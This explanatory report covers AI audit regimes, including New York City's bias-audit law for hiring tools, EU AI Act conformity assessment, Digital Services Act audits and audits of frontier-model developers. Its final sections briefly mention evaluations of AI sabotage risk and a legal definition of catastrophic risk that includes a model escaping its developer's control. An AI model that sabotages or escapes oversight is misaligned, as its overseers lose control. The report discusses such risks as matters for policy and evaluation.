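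When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. This method has a serious weakness, because it can miss disparities among the top scorers. In the invented vendor's ranking, the scoring rates are 52% for men and 48% for women, so an audit could correctly report a ratio of 0.92 even though employers that interview only the top tenth select women at about 54% of the men's rate. The rules set only a minimum, so an employer can and should ask the auditor to repeat the calculation at the cut-off it actually uses.

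### A low ratio is not a failure

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. One of DCWP's examples of a completed audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. According to DCWP's FAQ, the law requires no specific action after a bad result. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

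Readers usually judge the ratios by the four-fifths guideline, which comes from federal rules on employee selection. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a sign of possible disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. The women's ratio of 0.75 falls short. They would need a selection rate of 24%, or 192 successes instead of 180, to reach 0.8. Wright and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb. Neither a ratio of 0.79 nor one of 0.81 settles whether there was discrimination.

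The city sets no threshold for the ratio, but its formula is the same one that a discrimination investigator would use. Wright and colleagues argued in 2024 that an employer that published a low ratio would satisfy the city but might give evidence to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or to a private plaintiff. They knew of no official promise to protect employers who published.

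Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees about its use. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit, although courts may consider an employer's own testing.

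### How pooled data can hide one employer's result

Pooling data helps small employers, who might otherwise wait years to have enough, but it can also hide a bad result. In this hypothetical case, the employer from the example above pools its data with other employers that use the same tool.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | 0.75 |
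| The other employers | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 1,260 of 4,200 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone together | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,440 of 5,000 (28.8%) | 0.96 |

The employer may publish the pooled impact ratio of 0.96. Nobody has falsified anything, and the auditor had the employer's own figures, but an applicant who reads the summary learns nothing about that employer. The pooled employers don't have to be hiring for similar work, so the data could combine applicants for nursing jobs at a hospital with applicants for programming jobs at a bank.

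The remedy takes little extra work because the auditor already holds each contributor's data and could calculate its ratio separately. The rules don't require this, but an employer that wants to know how its own hiring works can ask the auditor for its ratio. A union or a journalist can ask the employer whether it has done so.

### Publishing, notifying and repeating

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their rates and their impact ratios. The employer also states when it began using the tool. It must leave this information up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The city has no central collection of reports, so anyone comparing employers has to visit each one's website.

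The employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can send the notice by post or email, put it in the job advertisement, or, for outside applicants, place a general notice on its website. Once a general notice has been up for ten business days, it covers later vacancies. The employer must also disclose what kind of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it.

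The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process or an accommodation, such as one for a disability. Under the rules, however, the law doesn't require the employer to provide another process, so many applicants can avoid the software only by not applying.

The employer has to stop using the tool if more than a year passes without a new audit. Changing the software doesn't move that deadline, so a vendor could release several new versions between audits.

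### Penalties

The law allows a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit or a published summary is a separate violation, and so is each failure to notify a candidate. The schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets the usual fines at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. An employer fined for each of 30 days would owe $43,725. City lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance.

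Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for one tool at $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer with a poor impact ratio might therefore risk a fine rather than publish the result, particularly if it thinks the city is unlikely to check.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested what a determined job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew these employers at random from a list mainly of organisations that had hired Cornell graduates and leading internship providers. They checked the students' findings, then emailed the employers to ask about anything missed and learned of two more audits.

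The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. None of the reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide what to do. The students sent no applications, so the study did not count notices that employers emailed to applicants. Its sample also leans towards professional jobs.

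In a later study, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find. By early November 2024, they had collected 44 reports covering 116 separate audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Their total and the earlier study's don't show growth from one year to the next, because the earlier study sampled employers and this one collected reports from anywhere.

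A missing report doesn't prove a violation. The employer may use no automated decision tool, may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. It may also be breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which of these is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which no outsider could check.

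The compliance rate is therefore unknown. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in the city, and 14 of those had published an audit. The rate would be 70% if only 20 of the 267 used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did.

There is better evidence that some employers withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But when Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, people in the audit trade told them that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the Cornell search began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped using the tool. Withholding probably doesn't fully explain why so few published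 ratios are low, because pooled data and the median cut-off can also produce better ratios than an individual employer's hiring would.

### The State Comptroller checks the city

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt give a detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

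The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read DCWP's procedures and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. They also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had found one problem, and the staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

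These are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and some companies may account for more than one. But the 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies with published audits, so the review covered employers that had made an effort and left out those that had published no audit.

The complaints system had worse problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP received very few real complaints and had not tried to find out why.

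DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that loses most complaints and seldom looks for violations won't see much evidence of them. The second is more persuasive, since Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told the City Council that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. Still, DCWP had hardly used the city's technology office, which was available to help with difficult cases.

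DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the complaints process, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it did not rule out reviewing some of them. An employer that publishes nothing is therefore still unlikely to be penalized unless somebody complains.

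### The charge of audit washing

A narrow audit can do harm by giving false reassurance, which critics call "audit washing" by analogy with ethics washing. An employer can advertise that an independent auditor has tested its software for bias when the auditor has only calculated a few ratios. The audit leaves out age, disability and job performance, and it may use other employers' data and a cut-off that this employer never applies. Schwarz, in *Testimony Regarding Tackling Bias in Automated Employment Decision Tools*, argued for the New York Civil Liberties Union that the law falls far short of comprehensive protection. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some auditors who have done these audits say they are not holistic evaluations of a hiring tool.

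Wright and colleagues criticize the law's design but think it has achieved some "first steps" by making employers measure what their software does and discuss whether they need it. One company told the researchers it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others becoming reluctant to use them even without enforcement. Abandoning the tools doesn't necessarily help applicants, because the human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software.

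A stronger argument for the law is that other people can check published numbers. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems because 32 companies had put their audits online. They could not have done the same with the reports behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which are confidential. Publication only helps if somebody does check, and for the first two years almost nobody in the city government did. The critics had the stronger case during that period, because an employer could get credit for an audit with little risk that an official would read it closely.

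Wright and colleagues propose several changes. The law could cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer claims to give it. This would largely remove the uncertainty about missing reports. Employers could file their audits in one public collection, in a standard format. The city could also set a minimum impact ratio.

The minimum ratio is the most doubtful of these. On its own, it would give employers with poor results another reason to hide them, so it would have to come after the central collection. It could also remove software that is better than the recruiters it replaces. If recruiters used to select women at 60% of the men's rate, software with a ratio of 0.75 is an improvement, but the audit does not include a figure for the recruiters. Wright and colleagues would like employers to report on the human process too.

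### What the city changed in 2026

The rules themselves appear unchanged. In August 2026, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's official page on the law, still directed employers to the original law and rule and listed no amendment.

The agency has changed more than the rules have. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the City Council in May that DCWP was authorized to have 561 staff, the most in its history, but had 409. His long list of recent enforcement actions included cases involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a used-car dealer, but none under Local Law 144.

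DCWP may start to scrutinise hiring software more closely. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a strategy for AI in which Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and mentions a new research and analytics division that could handle data-heavy investigations. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but DCWP does have more staff, and a first-time offender can no longer count on the agency being too small to notice.

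New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), the office would run its own complaints portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose fines itself. The bill was then awaiting a committee hearing. A working portal would fix the problem the Comptroller's test callers ran into, but it would do less for applicants who never learn that software rejected them and so have no reason to complain.

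## Meeting the European Union's assessment and audit rules

The European Union's AI Act puts most of the work of assessment on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, whereas New York City makes employers responsible for auditing the hiring software they use. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

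For most of the uses that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system without outside involvement. Only some systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, so older guides may give the wrong dates and, for some products, the wrong procedure.

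### Finding the right route

A system can be high-risk because of its use, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Annex III of the Act lists the uses in eight areas, and Annex I lists the product laws.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
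| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law says, with the AI requirements added to the assessment |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product law says; most of the AI Act does not apply directly |

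The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces the Act's rules for Annex III. The invented vendor's CV-ranking software falls under employment, so the vendor would do the assessment itself. It could pay an outside firm for a second opinion, but it would still have to do its own assessment.

Biometric systems recognise or classify people by features such as their faces. If such a system needs outside assessment, the provider may choose any notified body, unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. In that case, a public market surveillance authority carries out the assessment instead.

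Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows recognised standards, and the 2026 amendments confirm that adding high-risk AI doesn't take this option away. Products had caused the most confusion because an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product containing it "requires" third-party assessment, which sounds as if every such product must go to a notified body. To use the option, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. A manufacturer that has covered the product's mechanical safety but only half of the AI requirements can't skip the notified body.

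A provider can avoid the high-risk rules for a system in an Annex III area if the system meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that judgement, documents it and registers the system in a public database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The CV vendor couldn't use this exemption because its system profiles individuals, which always makes an Annex III system high-risk under the Act.

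The vendor's other product, which scores recorded interviews, may fall under the Act's ban on recognising emotions in the workplace if it infers enthusiasm from applicants' faces or voices. A conformity assessment would not make a banned product lawful, so a provider should check the list of banned practices before paying for one.

### How standards change the route

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the Act's requirements and, if it does, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

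One such standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management systems, the routines a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect.

EN 18286 alone does not let a provider of face-recognition software assess itself. It covers quality management, which the Act deals with separately, while the choice of assessment route depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Until the provider can also apply standards or official specifications for those requirements, it needs a notified body.

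This arrangement gives standards a lot of influence, because following one can both help a company comply and let it avoid assessment by a notified body. That is reasonable if the standard is precise, but a company could follow a standard that required only "appropriate accuracy" and skip the notified body without having proved much.

### When the provider assesses itself

The provider's own assessment has three parts, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the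 CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, registers the product.

This is a first-party declaration. A customer can tell from the CE mark, because a notified body's number follows the mark only if that body took part in the assessment. The mark on the CV-ranking software would have no number.

The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so the vendor has to decide what counts as acceptable bias and defend its choice. Suppose it tests only the top half of its ranking, where women do nearly as well as men. That choice is harder to defend under the Act than under New York's rules. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the uses described in sales material, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. If the vendor tells employers in its brochure to interview the top tenth, its assessment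 ought to cover that group.

Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which European privacy law protects strictly. The amended Act lets providers use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Among other conditions, the provider must delete the data afterwards and must not give other parties access to it. Read literally, the last condition would stop a provider from sharing the data with an outside bias auditor it had hired voluntarily. The auditor might have to send its code to the provider and watch the provider run it.

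Whether self-assessment works will depend on enforcement after sale. National market surveillance authorities can test systems and demand documents. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also get the vendor's documentation through the market surveillance authority. An equality body handling a rejected applicant's complaint could therefore see far more than an applicant in New York can, though the documentation wouldn't be public.

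The Commission may later require notified bodies to assess AI systems used in hiring and the other self-assessed areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to take on the extra systems. The number of notified bodies could easily decide the matter, since few organisations will train assessors for work that the law doesn't yet require.

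### What a notified body does

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare the faces of people entering a stadium with a list of banned supporters. It has no complete set of standards to follow, so it applies to a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure.

The company sends a notified body the system's technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. It also declares in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops it from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most favorable decision, although it can still make inquiries with them before it applies.

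The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and must give reasons. It also examines the documentation for the system itself. Its powers increase as its doubts do:

- It may have full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary, including by remote connection.
- It may ask the company for more evidence or more tests.
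- If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests of its own.
- It may examine the trained model, including its internal parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after every other reasonable means has failed.

In the stadium case, the company reports that its cameras wrongly match 0.1% of visitors, or 20 people in a crowd of 20,000. The notified body finds that all the test pictures were taken in daylight, though most games are in the evening. It asks for an evening test, but the company sends results from a single well-lit entrance. So the notified body runs its own test and gets 0.5%, which would mean 100 people wrongly stopped per game. It could probably do this without examining the model's internals.

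A notified body therefore combines the two methods that Lam and colleagues distinguished. It checks the company's tests first and runs its own only if it has to. Access to the data helps a great deal, because the daylight problem might never have appeared in a written summary.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. When the training data caused the failure, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the system must be retrained before the company applies again. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, a notified body must report every refusal, suspension and withdrawal to the national authority that oversees it. Notified bodies must also tell one another about refusals, so if the company applies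 to a second one, that body may already know about the first refusal.

### After the certificate

Certificates last up to five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*, and the notified body can extend them. While a certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the company's quality management system. It may also visit the premises where the company develops its AI systems and retest certified ones. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has to return every year.

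The rules on updates are stricter than those for a management certificate. If the stadium company plans a change that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. However, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This gives the provider a reason to describe future changes broadly, so an assessor should ask for limits, such as the lowest accuracy the system may reach before learning has to stop.

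If a certified system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem. The provider can appeal. The notified body can also be at fault. The Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the national authority to assess how a change to a notified body's designation affects the certificates it has issued, and to report within three months. The authority must also require the notified body to suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

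Outsiders see little of this. The audit report goes to the provider, and the notified body's staff are bound by professional secrecy. A football supporter wrongly stopped because of the cameras could find out that the system had a certificate, but not that the first evening test had gone badly.

### Who may be a notified body, and who pays it

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body also needs liability insurance and enough permanent expert staff to check any work it contracts out.

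Article 31 has good rules on conflicting business interests, but they don't address the fact that the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. The article also sets no limit on how many years the two may work together. As a safeguard, the national authority can restrict or withdraw the body's designation.

The 2026 amendments make an exception for some providers, who no longer choose their own assessor. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can take the work away at once if the body does it badly.

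Ghanem and Al-Bander would give an ordinary notified body a 2 out of 3 for who controls the auditor, because the auditee hires and pays it. The Commission's arrangement falls between 2 and 3, since a public authority appoints the assessor but the auditee still funds it. The appointment probably matters more than the source of the money, as the earlier discussion of client payment suggested. This exception will cover few systems, though, because most systems the AI Office supervises won't need a notified body.

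The AI Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to a system and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance. This oversight is closer to what most people imagine a European AI audit to be, but it happens after a system is sold and at the regulator's discretion.

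### Finding a notified body with the right designation

An organisation becomes a notified body by applying to a national authority, which checks it and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Only organisations that have been through this procedure may do a notified body's work under the Act, according to *Notification*, an explanation by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

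Article 35 requires the European Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. The number of bodies on the list is a poor guide to whether a particular provider can get an assessment, because each body is designated only for certain types of AI. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for these types. The stadium company would look for a notified body with codes AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video.

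Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported a warning from the association of medical-device notified bodies that too few organisations would be able to review AI devices. The later decision to postpone the rules suggests that the shortage was real, although the association's members also want faster designation for themselves. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* advises companies to book early because "demand is synchronised on one date".

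The amendments allow notified bodies that already work under a product law in Section A of Annex I to assess the AI in those products as well, if the authorities have already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for these products take effect. A manufacturer planning for the summer of 2028 should therefore ask whether its usual notified body has been designated or has only applied.

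### The dates, and the products that escape them

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. The European Union blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that had been slow to set up their authorities.

A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold. If the CV vendor sells one copy in November 2027, it can still sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

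Software rarely stays the same for long, and a significant change ends the exemption. But this gives the provider a reason to describe each update as minor, or to put off an improvement that would trigger an assessment. An employer buying hiring software in 2028 should ask whether the provider has assessed this version under the Act or is relying on the exemption. If the provider is relying on it, the employer can make an assessment a condition of the contract.

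### The code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't require providers to use an outside evaluator.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models in addition to running their own tests. They agree to give those evaluators enough access, information and time. They also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release for continued testing, including to a version with few safeguards.

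A company can skip the outside evaluation before release if it can show that the new model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible in principle, and the first avoids repeating a long evaluation for a trivial update. But the company makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and it also selects the evaluators.

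Signing the code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to, but the duties in the Act bind every provider. If the Commission has found the code adequate, a signatory can point to it to show how it meets those duties, while a company that hasn't signed must show compliance some other way. The code is weaker than a harmonised standard because the 2026 amendments state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't grant a presumption of conformity.

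If a signatory releases a model without any outside evaluation and has no good excuse, it breaks the code, but that isn't in itself an offence. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed in a duty under the Act, such as the duty to evaluate the model properly. Still, the company would find it harder to defend itself without an outside evaluation, and the Commission can demand information, have independent experts evaluate the model and impose fines. The code therefore has some force even though signing it is voluntary, but less than a statute that required an outside evaluation.

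### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, an EU law that came before the AI Act, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the serious risks their services create, including those from the algorithms that recommend content, and take measures to reduce them. An independent auditor must check every year whether they have met these and their other duties.

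When an AI system is part of one of these platforms, the 2026 amendments treat the platform's risk assessment, risk-reduction measures and audit as the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. The AI Office can still investigate on its own initiative.

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The law limits the resulting conflict of interest in three ways:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
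- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The ban on result-based fees removes the worst arrangement described earlier. The other two limits are weaker than they look. An audit firm may still sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice. The ten-year limit is also long, given that Gujarat's auditors filed false reports under a three-year limit.

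The access rules are better. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must explain any part of the work it couldn't complete, so a platform that withholds evidence risks having the gap described in public.

The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on the measures it will take. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish both that report and its own, though it may remove confidential information.

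Axon's ethics board had to ask for this kind of written reply, and New York's law doesn't require one. Readers can compare the recommendation with the reply to see whether the platform agreed to do what the auditor wanted, promised something vaguer or refused. The next year's audit should then show whether the platform did what it promised.

The criteria are the weak point of these audits because auditors can interpret some of them differently. The duty to keep a searchable public archive of advertisements is easy to check, and two auditors who try the search function should reach the same conclusion. But a platform's measures against serious risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the law gives no figure for any of those words. One auditor might check that the platform has a committee that reviews risks to teenagers, while another might set up test accounts and count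 how often the platform recommends videos about self-harm. Both could call their conclusion an opinion on the same duty, so readers should look at what the auditor did before looking at the opinion.

A negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission decides whether a very large platform has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It imposed its first such fine, €120 million, on X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025. The Commission found that X's blue tick misled users about which accounts were verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that the company obstructed researchers entitled to public data.

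The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, some months before the platforms published their first audit reports, so the audits did not start it. An outsider could also see all three faults fairly easily without an auditor's privileged access. Audits should be most useful for problems that aren't visible from outside, such as a recommendation system whose internal test results worried the staff. An enforcement decision on such a problem, covering the same duty and period as an audit, would be a much better test of whether the auditor had done its job.

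## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

No law in force in the United States requires a company to hire outsiders to audit its most capable AI models. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028. Until then, outside checks on frontier developers, the companies that train these models, depend mostly on what they agree to, either privately or by signing the EU's code of practice.

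### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside testers of these models include METR, a non-profit research group, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators have only black-box access, meaning that they can send the model questions and study its answers, as an ordinary user can. A few, mostly in work with government institutes, have also read internal company documents or the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers. Very few have white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's internal parameters.

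Companies reasonably fear leaks, since a stolen model could be worth billions. Technical safeguards may reduce this risk. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

An evaluator can publish only what its contract with the company allows, and the public rarely sees these contracts. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a document about the model's abilities and risks. Some of these documents mention outside testing without naming the testers or describing their methods, so readers don't know whom to ask about the findings.

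Either the company or the evaluator can usually end the arrangement, but the company has much less to lose. It can decline to offer access to its next model without breaking a contract or giving a reason. An evaluator that ends the arrangement loses its access and sometimes part of its funding. Companies also update their systems without inviting evaluators back, so a published result may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

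Evaluators also depend on a company's staff, who can explain how an internal test was run or mention one that nobody wrote up. Staff may hesitate to do so if they don't know what the company lets them tell an outsider. An evaluator could reduce this problem by agreeing with the company in writing, before the evaluation starts, on which staff may speak to it and about what.

### Four levels of assurance

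Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier developer state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in this table are their rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration | What a reader may conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, from the outside, with its filters on or off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | The system has no glaring problems, if what the company told the auditor is true | $300,000–$600,000 |
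| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, unredacted safety documents, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Months at least | The company did what it says it did in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Several years | The auditor would have caught most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
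| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the computer hardware and surprise inspections | Continuous | Even a determined attempt to deceive the auditor would probably have failed | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company reports that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor at AAL-1 asks the model its own questions and finds nothing alarming. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, reads the records of how staff decided to release the model, and checks that customers use the same model it examined. At AAL-3, the auditor compares the company's records of computing power with its list of models to look for a large model that nobody mentioned.

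The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 its authors thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment, and that the top two levels might be feasible in 2027. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its AI among the first AAL-1 audits. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but would probably miss a system that the company never mentioned, or staff who don't do what the documents describe. Three of the authors work for METR, and several others work for organisations that would gain from more demand for audits.

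The paper argues that most current assessments don't deserve to be called audits. A financial auditor works to common standards, sees confidential records and gives an opinion on the whole company's accounts. An AI evaluator usually tests one model, once, using its own methods, and pays little attention to how the company makes decisions. Even an AAL-1 audit would not qualify as an audit in some other fields, because the auditor takes so much on trust. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

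### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. The details below come from the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue does not qualify unless a large company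 controls it.

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

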